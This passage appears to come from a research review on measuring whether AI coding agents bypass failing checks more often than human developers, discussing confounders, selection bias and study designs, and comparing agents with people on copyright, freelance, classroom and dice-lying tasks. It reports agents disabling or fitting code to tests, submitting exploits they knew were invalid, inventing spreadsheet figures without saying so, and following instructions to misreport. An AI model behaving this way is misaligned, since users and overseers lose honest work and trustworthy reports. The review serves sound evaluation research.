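Even if researchers knew who wrote every pull request and which ones contained a bypass, agents could appear to bypass checks more often just because they work in laxer projects or on harder tasks. Project strictness and task difficulty would then be *confounders*, factors that affect both who does the work and how likely a bypass is.

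### From the task to the record

Some kinds of projects use agents more than others. Milanese and colleagues found that agents do more of their work in Java repositories whose pull requests change tests less often. Agents will seem more prone to bypass checks than they are if those projects also enforce their checks less strictly, but less prone if companies with strict rules adopt agents most. Cynthia and colleagues found that agent use also varies widely among peripheral developers, and an occasional contributor may not know a project's checks as well as a maintainer does.

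According to Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, developers mostly give agents repetitive, simple and well-structured work, such as documentation, dependency updates and tests. Between 18% and 25% of the merged agent pull requests that Soualhi and Suleiman studied contained only maintenance of this kind. A documentation change rarely fails a test, so such work lowers the agents' bypass rate per pull request. However, in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 39.9% of agents' pull requests had several purposes, compared with 12.2% of developers'. A developer might have split the same work into two or three pull requests, so a single agent pull request may run into more failures, which may raise the agents' rate.

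Whether agents get the more difficult tasks is less clear. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 38% of developers said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. If those tasks are the difficult ones, agents get easier work and have less reason to bypass checks. But 59% said they keep tasks that they can do faster or more easily themselves, which would leave agents with harder work. A label such as "bug fix" doesn't show how difficult a task is, because fixing a bug can mean correcting a typo or investigating for a week.

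Some projects produce more check failures than others, whoever writes the code, because they have more checks or have tests that fail at random. Whichever group works more in such projects will have more bypasses per pull request. Its rate per opportunity may be lower, though, because many easily repaired failures increase the denominator.

Permissions can also distort the comparison, since someone who can't merge can't override a failed build. In one of Soualhi and Suleiman's datasets, 50.4% of maintainers' pull requests had an outside review, compared with 71.4% of those from external contributors. An agent with its own account often has fewer rights than a maintainer, which makes developers as a group look worse. An agent that works through a maintainer's account has the maintainer's rights, so it would look worse when compared with external contributors.

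Finally, reviewers decide which changes enter the main code. If they reject one group's bypasses more strictly, that group will appear to bypass checks less often in a dataset of merged work.

### How pooling can reverse the result

In this invented example, developers and agents each open 1,000 pull requests in two projects.

| Project | Developers' bypasses | Agents' bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18 of 900 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
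| Lax | 20 of 100 (20%) | 135 of 900 (15%) |
| Both together | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) | 136 of 1,000 (13.6%) |

Agents bypass checks less often than developers in both projects, yet their overall rate is 3.6 times as high. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises because nine tenths of the agents' pull requests come from the lax project, where everybody bypasses checks more often, while nine tenths of the developers' come from the strict one. Pooling data has also changed published results about agents, including their merge rates.

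Each group's overall rate is an average of its two project rates, weighted by the share of its work in each project. The agents' overall rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 15% = 13.6%. A fair comparison gives both groups the same weights. If the agents had divided their work between the projects as the developers did, their rate would have been 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4%, against the developers' 3.8%. If the developers had divided their work as the agents did, their rate would have been 18.2%, against the agents' 13.6%.

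A significance test would make the problem worse here. The pooled difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference within each project could easily be, because one of the two groups has only 100 pull requests in each project. A researcher would therefore have stronger evidence for the wrong conclusion than for the right one. Adding more pull requests from the same projects, in the same proportions, would only make the pooled result look more certain.

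The 13.6% is still useful for deciding where to send reviewers, but it doesn't show that either project would have more bypasses if agents replaced its developers.

Analyzing each project separately is not always enough, because the same reversal can occur within one project if agents mostly fix bugs and developers mostly write documentation.

### Counting only merged work

A dataset of merged pull requests leaves out many of the occasions on which an agent could have bypassed a check, because merging depends on the checks. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests and found that developers had merged 71.5% of them, with rates ranging from 43.0% for Copilot to 82.6% for Codex. The unmerged pull requests were larger and had failed more checks, and the odds of a merge were about 15% lower for each additional failed check.

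Studying only merged pull requests can hide a difference or create one. Suppose developers and agents each bypass a check in 50 of 1,000 pull requests. Maintainers merge 80% of the clean pull requests from both groups and 80% of the developers' bypasses, but only 40% of the agents' bypasses. The merged data will then contain 40 bypasses in 800 pull requests for developers (5%) and 20 in 780 for agents (2.6%). Agents will appear to bypass checks about half as often as developers, although both groups did so at the same rate.

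A bypass can get a change merged, for example when disabling a failing test makes the build pass. Suppose developers and agents each meet 100 failing checks, each on a separate pull request, and each group bypasses 10. Developers repair 60 and abandon 30, while agents repair 40 and abandon 50. If every bypassed or repaired change is merged, the merged data will include bypasses of 10 of the developers' 70 failing checks (14%) and 10 of the agents' 50 (20%). The agents look worse only because they abandoned more changes, which is an honest response to a failing check.

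Including unmerged work solves both problems, but it brings in pull requests that people closed for unrelated reasons. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found an identifiable failure by the agent in only 126 of 353 rejected agent pull requests (35.7%). Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejections, of which 228 had received no meaningful human attention and 142 were duplicates.

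Unmerged work also differs between the groups. Barrak and colleagues estimate that 28.7% of developers' rejected infrastructure pull requests were never meant to be merged. The figure was 3.4% for pull requests where only the commits showed traces of an agent, and 0.6% for those that disclosed the agent. A developer who disables a test in a throwaway experiment isn't trying to get anything past the project's checks. A study should therefore include unmerged pull requests but exclude drafts and declared experiments, using the same rule for both groups.

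### Adjusting for the size of a change

Agents' pull requests tend to be larger than developers'. In Milanese and colleagues' data, the median agent pull request changed 93 lines of Java, compared with 52 for the median human one. Researchers often adjust for size because a bigger change has more places where a bypass could occur. This adjustment is right if developers give agents bigger jobs.

But agents may also write more code for the same job. Pull request size is then a *mediator*, a step through which the agent affects the outcome, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure. Suppose each 100 lines of code carry a 1% chance of a bypass, whoever writes them, and an agent needs 300 lines for a task that a developer completes in 100. The agent will bypass a check on about three times as many tasks, but a comparison of pull requests of equal size will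 show no difference. A manager deciding whether to use agents needs the comparison per task.

Size is probably both a confounder and a mediator, so a study should report its result with and without adjusting for it. The same applies to the number of failed checks, the number of review comments and the time to merge, which all arise after the author starts work.

### Benchmark tasks and everyday work

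When agents on a benchmark are compared with developers in a repository, nearly everything differs between the two groups, from the tasks they work on to how their work is recorded. On a benchmark, the agent often has nobody to ask for help. The tasks also usually come with tests that fail at the start, so agents have an opportunity to bypass a check on nearly every task, whereas developers have one on only some of their pull requests.

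Dividing by opportunities removes that difference but not the others. Soualhi and Suleiman point out that benchmarks usually run their tests locally and return the result immediately, while a project's CI runs on remote servers after the author has submitted the change. An agent that sees test results after every edit can keep adjusting its code to fit them. We therefore can't tell from a developer's everyday work what the same person would do on the benchmark.

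### Comparisons within a repository

In the invented example, a mixed-effects model with a separate baseline for each repository, like the one Milanese and colleagues used, would compare 1% with 2% in the strict project and 15% with 20% in the lax one. This approach requires enough work by both humans and agents in the same repository. Milanese and colleagues found signs of agent activity in 22,932 Java repositories, but only 391 of them remained at the end. The result applies to projects where humans and agents both contribute, and may not hold where agents write almost everything.

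The comparison is valid only if, within a repository and after the adjustments, agents and developers work on tasks that make bypassing checks equally tempting. This condition isn't met if developers keep the hard tasks for themselves. Milanese and colleagues acknowledge that they adjusted for repository and size but not for the type or difficulty of the task.

Another weakness is that the model has no term for the date, even though agents' pull requests became common only from the middle of 2025 and 40% of them date from the last two months of the 16-month study. If a project tightened its rules in early 2026, the model would attribute the improvement to the agents. Barrak and colleagues included the month in their models, which adjusts for changes that affect all projects at once but not for a change in a single project.

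Bypasses are also rarer than test changes, so many repositories will have none from either group. Those repositories provide almost no information about the ratio between the two rates, and a few busy projects may therefore determine the result.

### Matched pairs

Barrak and colleagues made the comparison more concrete by pairing agent and human pull requests from the same repositories. They used each human pull request only once and took at most 20 pairs from any repository. The paired pull requests were a median of seven days apart, and 74% of the pairs fell in the same size class.

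*McNemar's test* then asks whether the pairs that disagree split evenly. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the agent introduced a problem and *c* the number in which only the developer did, the usual corrected statistic is:

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

In 355 pairs, only one of the two pull requests introduced a problem, and these pairs were split 179 to 176 between the two groups. This gives a test statistic of 4 ÷ 355, or about 0.01. If the two groups were equally likely to introduce a problem, a split at least this uneven would occur 92% of the time. Both pull requests introduced a problem in 95 pairs, 3.4 times as many as expected by chance. Evidently the project mattered a good deal, so it was worthwhile to match pull requests within projects. Barrak and colleagues also repeated the test on pairs in which both pull requests were merged, and the rates were again almost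 equal (8.9% for agents and 8.8% for developers).

For rarer events, the same number of pairs would give a much less precise estimate. If each group bypassed a check in 1% of its pull requests, only one pull request would bypass a check in about 52 of the 2,645 pairs. If those 52 pairs were split evenly between the groups, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 0.6 to 1.7.

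Stricter matching leaves less data to compare. Soualhi and Suleiman paired agent pull requests that changed infrastructure with agent pull requests that didn't. They matched on the agent, the part of the codebase, the programming language, and whether the change touched tests, and then required a similar number of application files. In their larger dataset, 292 of 979 pull requests had no acceptable match, mostly because they were too large. Matching on whether a change touched tests would be a mistake in a study of bypasses. Disabling a test is itself a test change, so this rule would partly match on the outcome being measured.

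Matching pairs doesn't correct for differences the researchers didn't match on. Of two pull requests opened in the same week, one may be a routine update and the other a difficult repair.

### The same developer with and without an agent

Some developers write part of their code themselves and give the rest to an agent. Comparing a developer's own work with their agent's work in the same repository removes stable differences between developers in skill, permissions and respect for the rules. Cynthia and colleagues' data would be a reasonable starting point, because all 1,701 developers in it had opened pull requests before January 2025 and later used an agent.

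The design's main weakness is that developers choose which tasks to give an agent. A developer who delegates dull updates and keeps interesting problems will have two very different sets of work, and the survey suggests that such choices are common. In it, 51% of respondents said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. People may also delegate more during a busy month, when they would have bypassed more checks anyway. Comparing pull requests from the same weeks helps with the effect of busy periods, but only assigning tasks at random would fully remove the effect of task choice.

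The result would also apply only to developers who write code both with and without an agent, because those who now always use one have no recent unassisted work to compare.

### Before and after a project adopts an agent

A *difference-in-differences* study compares how projects change after adopting an agent with how similar projects change over the same period:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

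If the bypass rate rises from 2% to 4% in the adopting projects and from 2% to 3% in the others, the estimated effect is one percentage point. Subtracting the second increase from the first removes the influence of whatever is constant about each project and whatever affects all projects equally.

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), He, Miller and colleagues used this design to study Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They searched GitHub for Cursor's configuration files and used the date of the first commit that touched one as the adoption date. This gave them 806 repositories with at least ten stars, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 repositories that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main language and a similar estimated probability of adopting it, based on age and recent activity.

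The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without Cursor the adopters would have changed in the same way as the others. Nobody can observe that, but He and colleagues compared the two groups' trends between six and two months before adoption and found no significant divergence. The check can't detect a change that coincides with adoption, such as a new lead developer who introduces Cursor and relaxes the rules.

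After projects adopted Cursor, static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42% on average. Projects also added much more code, but only in the first two months. The warning and complexity results depend on the statistical method, however. Because projects adopted Cursor at different times, an ordinary regression may use early adopters as the comparison for later ones. He and colleagues avoided this by using only observations without Cursor to predict what would have happened in each project had it not adopted the tool. A second method that also avoids the problem gave a 10% fall in warnings and a 4% fall in complexity, neither statistically significant. He and colleagues think the second method may lack statistical power, since few projects adopted Cursor in any one month, but they advise caution about both findings.

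The study's estimate of Cursor's effect also depends on what the model adjusts for. In another model, which tracked each project from month to month, the size of the codebase accounted for most of the variation in warnings, and Cursor had no significant effect of its own. Cursor probably added warnings mostly by adding code. The 30% isn't a clean estimate of Cursor's total effect either, because the first model also adjusted for lines of code.

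A similar study of bypasses would measure the effect on a whole project, not the difference between agents' and developers' rates. Suppose agents wrote a fifth of the pull requests after adoption and developers behaved as before. If the project's rate rose by one percentage point, the rate for agents' pull requests would be five points higher than for the work they replaced. But developers may start accepting failing builds because agents produce so many, and both groups' rates may then rise together. In that case, a within-repository comparison would show no gap, while difference-in-differences would show the increase.

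Adoption is hard to measure, since a configuration file doesn't show how many of the team used Cursor. He et al. also found possible signs of other AI tools in 382 of the adopting repositories, and the comparison projects may have used such tools too, which would make the measured effect smaller. In bypass studies, the file that marks adoption can also contain instructions to the agent. Each instruction is a new check, so the number of opportunities to bypass one may jump on the day the comparison begins.

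### Testing for hidden bias

Researchers can look for confounders they haven't measured by choosing an outcome that agents should not be able to affect. He and colleagues' test of the months before adoption works this way, because Cursor can't affect what happened before a project adopted it. In a repository study, a good choice would be failures that already existed on the main branch when the author began work, since the author can't have caused them. If agents' pull requests inherit such failures more often than developers' do, the two groups probably work at different times or in different parts of the project, and the main comparison is likely to be biased too. Equal rates are only partly reassuring, because they wouldn't reveal whether developers keep the hardest tasks. A task's difficulty has little to do with whether the main branch was already broken.

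Researchers can also calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio *R* above 1, a formula from epidemiology called the *E-value* gives the minimum strength:

E = *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

If agents bypass checks in 3% of pull requests and developers in 2%, *R* is 1.5 and E is about 2.4. An unmeasured condition, such as a hard task, could explain the whole gap if it were about 2.4 times as common in the agents' work and made a bypass about 2.4 times as likely. Either number could be smaller if the other were larger. Researchers should make the same calculation for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1, because chance may account for part of the gap.

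A confounder can reverse a result even when the E-value is large. In the pooled example, *R* is 3.6 and E is 6.6. The lax project accounts for 90% of the agents' pull requests and 10% of the developers', a ratio of 9, and developers bypass checks ten times as often there as in the strict project. A confounder with these two ratios can inflate a risk ratio by a factor of up to 9 × 10 ÷ (9 + 10 − 1) = 5, which is more than enough to reverse the result. Real projects can differ this much. In Bhatta and colleagues' study, the share of commits that deleted tests was eleven times as high in one project as in another.

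### A specification for a repository study

The study should include public repositories with at least ten pull requests from each group in the same year and at least one failing check in each group. It shouldn't select projects by popularity alone. In Barrak and colleagues' data, the most active 1% of repositories held between 19% and 36% of a group's pull requests. A cap of 50 pull requests from each group in each repository, which they used in part of their analysis, would keep a few projects from dominating the comparison.

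An **opportunity** is the first time a particular check fails on a particular pull request. Cancelled and skipped runs don't count as failures. Researchers should mark checks that were already failing on the main branch and analyse them separately, because they are used to test for hidden bias. The study should include both merged and unmerged pull requests.

For each opportunity, raters decide whether anyone bypassed the check within 30 days, a window that covers at least 98% of the merged pull requests in both of Soualhi and Suleiman's datasets. A bypass means disabling or weakening the failing test, fitting the code to the test's particular cases, suppressing the warning, changing the configuration so that the check no longer applies, or merging despite the failure. Repairing the code or abandoning the change does not count as a bypass. Raters should separately record authorized bypasses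 and overrides by whoever merged the change. They need the individual commits as well as any squashed commit.

**Model.** If *p* is the probability that a failing check ends in a bypass, a suitable main model is:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = repository's baseline + month + type of check + type of task + author's permissions + (average gap + repository's own deviation) × agent

Permissions refer to the account that opened the pull request. The main model excludes pull request size because using an agent may affect it. The standard errors should account for multiple failures in the same pull request, and the results should include the difference in percentage points as well as the odds ratio. The study would need about 1,800 independent failing checks from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between bypass rates of 10% and 13%, and more in practice because failures cluster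 within projects.

**Sensitivity analyses.** Each of these changes one decision:

| Change to the analysis | Problem it tests |
|---|---|
| Divide by pull requests instead of failing checks | Developers may repair more failures before they push |
| Include only merged pull requests | Selection by reviewers |
| Add the size of the change | Bigger tasks, or longer code for the same task |
| Use matched pairs from the same repository and month | Dependence on the form of the model |
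| Compare only developers who work both with and without agents | Differences between people |
| Leave out each of the largest projects in turn | One project driving the result |
| Vary the assumed share of unmarked agent work | Mislabelled authors |
| Calculate the E-value | Unmeasured difficulty of tasks |

Researchers should choose the main model before they see how often each group bypassed checks. Otherwise they could pick whichever version gives the more striking result.

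## What happens when people and agents get the same tasks?

Giving people and agents the same tasks ensures that neither group gets harder or more tempting work, but very few studies do this. In the closest one so far, the task was to choose a picture, not to write code, and the rule was copyright law. People and agents broke the rule about equally often when nobody mentioned it, but when told to follow it, people broke it less often than agents did.

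### Choosing pictures under copyright law

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) asked people and agents to choose one photograph for a new outdoor business. The photograph was for the top of a website's home page in one task, for T-shirts and caps in another, and for the cover of an investor slide deck in the third.

Every task used the same 200 photographs. Half came from the US National Park Service and were free for anyone to use. The other half came from DepositPhotos, a commercial picture library, and nothing suggested that the business had a licence for them. The researchers paired each free photograph with a commercial one of similar subject and quality, and made sure that no watermark identified the commercial ones. To tell them apart reliably, a participant had to read the copyright notice in the photograph's metadata. Choosing a DepositPhotos photograph counted as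 a violation. Unlike an impossible task, each of these tasks had an honest solution, because 100 of the photographs were free to use.

The instructions came in four versions. The neutral one didn't mention copyright, the second asked for a picture the user could use under US copyright law, and the third said the job was urgent. The fourth also said the job was urgent, and added that there was no need to worry about whether the user had the right to use the picture.

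Hui and colleagues recruited 176 fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies, and randomly assigned them to the four versions. They paid $12 an hour for a task they expected to take 15 minutes. They described the study as one about design decisions so that people wouldn't think about copyright unless the instructions mentioned it. Afterwards they explained the real purpose and let people withdraw their data. They also tested 11 models, the newest from December 2025, and ran each one 240 times on every combination of task and instruction.

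The table gives the share of violations, averaged over the three tasks, for people and four of the models. The first two models are proprietary, and anyone can download the other two.

| | Neutral | Respect copyright | Urgent | Urgent, don't worry about copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.3% | 2.2% | 35.8% | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.3% | 10.8% | 40.4% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 13.3% | 42.9% | 25.8% |
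| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 18.8% | 47.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.0% | 24.6% | 54.2% | 65.7% |

On individual tasks, people who were told to respect copyright violated it between 0% and 6.6% of the time, compared with roughly 10% to 18% for the proprietary models. Telling people not to worry about copyright raised their rate to about half, but all seven proprietary models had fewer violations with that instruction than with the neutral one. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may have made these models more careful.

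Each human percentage is based on only about 15 people, because the study split 176 participants across four instructions and three tasks. The published percentages fit groups of that size, since 35.7% is 5 of 14 people and 6.6% is 1 of 15. Across the three tasks, about 45 people were told to respect copyright, and only one of them seems to have chosen a commercial picture.

Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest violation rate of any model under that instruction, at 10%. If people's true rate were also 10%, a group of 45 would include at most one violation about 5% of the time. People therefore probably followed the instruction better than the models, but the size of the difference is uncertain, because three more violations would have raised the human rate to 9%.

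The other human results are even less certain. Under the neutral instruction, the 95% confidence interval for people runs from about 24% to 51%, which includes the rate of every model tested. The data are consistent with people being as careless as agents, or more careful by a fairly large margin. The rise from 36% to 48% under the dismissive instruction could easily be due to chance.

### Were the tasks really equivalent?

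Half of the pictures were commercial, so someone who ignored copyright and chose purely by looks would break the rule about 50% of the time. If everyone who ignored the notices chose evenly between the two kinds of picture, the 36% violation rate for people in the neutral condition would mean that about 73% of them ignored the notices, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. On the same assumption, about 4% of people and 22% of Opus's runs would still have ignored the notices when told to respect copyright.

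The neutral condition therefore mostly measures whether people and agents think of copyright without a reminder. Only the instruction to respect copyright is equivalent to a written check in a software project. Llama 4 Scout's 66% under the dismissive instruction is too high for indifference alone to explain, so something must have drawn it towards the commercial pictures. The study doesn't show what that was.

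Hui and colleagues also read the records of 100 violations by three of the models. In about 45% of them, the agent never opened the metadata. In another 25%, it saw the notice but forgot it or explained it away, for example by assuming that the user had already bought the rights to anything in the project folder. In about 10%, mostly under the two urgent instructions, the agent recognised the risk but put the user's wishes first. The rest varied and included invented file names. The analysis covered only agents, so it is unclear whether people committed violations for the same reasons.

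The two groups also used different interfaces. People saw a gallery of photographs and could click on any one for details, including its copyright status. Agents received a written caption for each picture they viewed and had to call a separate tool to read the copyright notice. This probably favoured people, because someone who clicked on a picture out of curiosity could find the notice by accident, while an agent could check a picture's content, dimensions and file size without seeing it.

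The agents probably had an advantage on time. The instructions were to inspect all 200 pictures before deciding, but people were paid for 15 minutes, which allows 4.5 seconds per picture, so they had a good reason to stop early.

The human rate could also have been lowered if people who learned that they had broken copyright law were more likely to withdraw their data. Hiding the study's purpose was sensible, since people might have been more careful if they had known it. Knowing the purpose may affect agents less. In *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark of opportunities to cheat, agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested cheated no less than the others.

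The human rate also comes from 45 different people, while the model's comes from one system run hundreds of times, so similar rates can mean different things. A human rate of 36% could mean that about a third of people never think about copyright, while the rest always do. A model's 38% is how often the same system goes wrong on the same request. An employer can choose careful people, but can't tell in advance which runs of a model will go wrong.

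The biggest limitation for the question of coding agents is that the website task used a finished page template and required no programming. The participants were also members of the public, whereas a professional web developer would probably know that stock photographs need a licence. Hui and colleagues propose a software version in which agents choose between code libraries with permissive and restrictive licences. This would be closer to a real check, because some projects scan their dependencies for forbidden licences.

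### Freelancers and agents on the same jobs

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared professionals with agents on 16 office tasks. Four of the tasks were in engineering, including reporting a project's test coverage and troubleshooting a development set-up. The others involved data analysis, administration, writing and design. For each task, the researchers hired three freelancers through Upwork after checking their portfolios and client ratings, which gave them 48 recordings of people working. Four agents also attempted every task: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two different models.

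The human and agent records are unusually well matched because the freelancers installed a tool that saved their mouse and keyboard actions along with screenshots. This gave the researchers a step-by-step account of how people worked, much like an agent's trajectory. Software then divided each recording into steps and described the purpose of each. Researchers could use records like these to look for skipped checks that a finished file would not reveal.

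However, Wang and colleagues give examples of fabrication, not a rate for each group. In one task, an agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the bills, so it invented plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this, even in its written reasoning. In another, an agent had trouble extracting figures from the company reports it had been given, so it searched the web for reports to use instead. Replacing the files can bring in the wrong data without the user knowing, though it isn't fabrication.

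The automatic descriptions were little help in finding such cases. When the agent invented the bills, the software described the step as extracting data from the receipts, which was what the user had asked for. Someone had to compare that description with what the agent had actually done to find the fabrication. A count based on the descriptions would have missed it, and could have missed similar conduct by freelancers.

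Both groups did the same jobs, but the agents had more reason to fabricate results. People can easily read a scanned bill, so the freelancers had no reason to invent the figures. Agents that couldn't read it had to either admit failure or make something up. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', so they must have faced that choice more often. To compare the two groups' honesty, researchers would also need jobs that people can't finish, such as a bill with an illegible total.

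The freelancers also had more to lose than an agent, which has no reputation to protect. They charged an average of $24.79 per job and depended on their ratings for future work. Their work wasn't purely human, because 24.5% of their workflows involved AI tools. Most of these freelancers used AI for a single step, but about a quarter relied on it for the whole job. If an AI tool had invented a number and the freelancer hadn't noticed, the recording would have counted as human work.

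These results are now mainly of historical interest. The two OpenHands agents ran on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and many of the agents' failures came from poor vision, which has improved since. No later study seems to have recorded professionals and current agents doing the same tasks and counted fabrication in both groups.

### Students who fit their code to the tests

Programming students have often been in almost the same position as a coding agent, because software grades their code and they can see some of the tests. *Smart Like a Fox* (Kratzke, 2019) looked for tricks in two first-semester Java courses in Lübeck, Germany, where 192 students handed in 3,344 pieces of work.

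One assignment asked for a function that counts how often a character appears in a text, ignoring case. The grading report showed students the test inputs and expected outputs. Some students wrote a separate line for each test, so that the function returned, for example, 1 for the letter "a" and the text "Abc", and 3 for "!" and "!!!". One of these solutions returned 42 for every other input. Agents did the same thing on the false leap-year test, but the students could have passed every test with a correct function.

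Kratzke inspected 570 of the submissions and found 66 cases of this kind. In another 31, students evaded the problem in some other way. In six, they called the teacher's solution, whose name appeared in the error message if they misspelled their function's name. Two submissions contained code that attacked the grader, for instance by printing a line that it would read as a mark of 100.

The 66 cases make up 2.0% of all 3,344 submissions, which is a minimum because the uninspected submissions may contain more. Dividing by the 570 inspected submissions wouldn't give a reliable rate, because most of those were chosen for looking suspicious, for example because the code had an unusual number of conditions or the marks suddenly jumped to full. Kratzke warns that the search was meant to identify kinds of tricks, not to measure how common they are.

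Kratzke also estimates that about 15% of the students used tricks. That would be 29 people, with an average of between three and four of the 105 cases of all kinds each. Most students apparently never used tricks, even though they didn't know that anyone was studying their submissions and detection had no consequences. The reward was also modest, since solving more than half of the assignments let a student take a further test, which could earn a 10% bonus in the written exam.

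The most comparable figures for agents come from the solvable contest problems that Gabor and colleagues used, where Codex hard-coded answers on 0.7% and Claude Code on 2.1%. These rates are close to the students' minimum, but the students were beginners doing short exercises, while the agents were attempting hard problems. Still, the similarity suggests that a low rate of hard-coding on solvable tasks isn't unique to agents.

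*Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (2026) describes a grading system that rejects any solution far more complex than the teacher's, partly because frustrated students may list every test case in a long chain of conditions. The paper doesn't report how many students do this.

Failing a hidden test doesn't prove that somebody cheated. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) compared students in an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis, with two repair programs that predate language models. After each submission, the students learned how many tests their work had passed, but not what the tests were. Their grade depended on that number.

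The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of the students' programs and had the repair software try to fix them, guided by the same tests the students had used. They then ran the students' final versions and the software's repairs on a second set of tests that neither had used. Both the students' and the software's code often passed the first set but failed some of the second, and the difference between students and software was not statistically significant.

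The students never saw the tests, so they could hardly have written code to match particular inputs, and their failures on the second set must have been mostly honest errors. An agent's code may also pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones because of an honest error, so a study that counted every such case as a bypass would wrongly count honest errors in both groups. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) revisits the problem for language models, using the same distinction between visible and hidden tests.

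Bypasses are hard to count in programming contests, although the contestants' skill and strong reason to pass may make contests a better source than classrooms in other respects. A wrong solution that passes weak tests has usually passed by luck. It counts as a bypass only if the contestant knew the tests, for instance through a leak, and wrote code to match them. No published count of such cases seems to exist.

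No one seems to have given people an impossible coding task, either. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested only language models in its 600 episodes, although programmers could do the same tasks without any changes to them.

### Lying about dice and taxes

Psychologists and economists have much better data on human cheating, but it doesn't come from software work. In the standard experiment, a participant sees a die roll and reports the number, and higher reports earn more money. Researchers have used versions of this experiment in hundreds of studies, and the results predict some behavior outside the lab, such as travelling without a ticket.

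*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used ten die rolls and paid one cent per point reported. About 95% of the people who reported their own rolls were completely honest. They had little to gain from lying, since the rolls added up to 35 and reporting a six every time would have earned only 25 cents more. The rolls also appeared on a computer screen, and people lie less in that version than when they roll a die in private.

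People were much less honest when they could give a machine a general goal instead of exact instructions. When they had to specify which number the machine should report for each die roll, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they only had to set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. The machines in this part of the study were simple programs that followed their instructions, so the change came entirely from the people.

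In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and human participants and language models then had to report the die rolls. The human participants earned more if they followed the instructions. The researchers repeated this with a tax exercise in which under-reporting income reduced a donation to the Red Cross.

When told to report the dice honestly, both people and models overwhelmingly did so. When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied about 25% to 40% of the time across the two exercises, while the models complied roughly 60% of the time in the tax exercise and 95% in the die-roll exercise. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all long superseded.

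Köbis and colleagues then tried to stop the models from cheating. In the die-roll exercise, every model except GPT-4 still mostly cheated after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. In the tax exercise, the same reminder at the end of the user's message made all of them except Llama mostly honest. An explicit ban on misreporting, also at the end of the user's message, worked best in both exercises. The researchers didn't test these warnings on people, so the experiment can't show whether people or models respond better to a ban.

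Lying about dice rolls is also a poor proxy for bypassing a failing test. A participant who misreports a roll knows the report is false, whereas a developer who disables a test may believe, often correctly, that the test is wrong.

### When somebody states the rule

Most people in the die-roll experiment refused to cheat when told to. In the copyright experiment, 48% of people used a commercial picture after the user dismissed the question of copyright, which is about the rate that choosing without looking would produce, and the proprietary models were more careful. But Köbis and colleagues' die-roll participants would have had to state something they knew to be false, while Hui and colleagues' copyright participants only had to skip a check they might not have made anyway. Telling a developer not to bother with a check is probably closer to the copyright request.

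In both experiments, people and agents differed most clearly when the instructions addressed the rule directly. With no mention of copyright, people and the best models had similar violation rates. With an instruction to respect it, the rate fell by 34 percentage points for people and 28 for Opus, from nearly the same starting level. So far, the gap seems to depend more on how each group responds to an explicit rule than on what it does without one. This conclusion is tentative because there was one human violation in about 45 attempts, so chance could explain the difference between the two falls.

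It may not hold for coding agents either, because their response to instructions varies so much. Stricter wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's bypasses on one set of impossible tasks but lowered them only modestly on another. In a chess task in *CheatBench*, cheating fell sharply after the researchers changed one sentence to ask agents to show their ability against other players instead of to beat the best chess programs, although the change added no rule. Even knowing that a shortcut is invalid may not stop an agent, since Prasad and colleagues found that agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid.

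Nobody knows how much the same wording changes would affect programmers. If programmers almost always follow a written ban on editing tests, an agent that breaks it 10% of the time is much worse, even if agents and programmers behave alike in projects without a ban. If programmers also ignore the ban when a deadline is close, the difference could be small or favour the agent.

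## What experiment would give a fair human baseline?

Researchers could give professional developers and several coding agents the same *tickets* (written requests for a fix or a feature), including some with a check that nobody can reasonably satisfy. They would need roughly 90 to 175 developers to distinguish a bypass rate of 5% from one of 10%. The larger of METR's two trials of developers with and without AI had 57.

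### What goes wrong with human baselines

*Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, and applies it to 115 of them. It concludes that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure how people and models differ. In a study of bypasses, the most important choices are how many people take part, who they are, what instructions and tools they get, how they are paid and what the researchers publish.

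Whom to recruit depends on the question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This suits a test of general reasoning, but most of those adults couldn't complete a programming ticket. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar games, recruited 21 to 30 students per game and compared agents with the highest scorers. That is a sensible way to measure how well people can play, but in a study of bypasses it could select people who scored high by bypassing checks.

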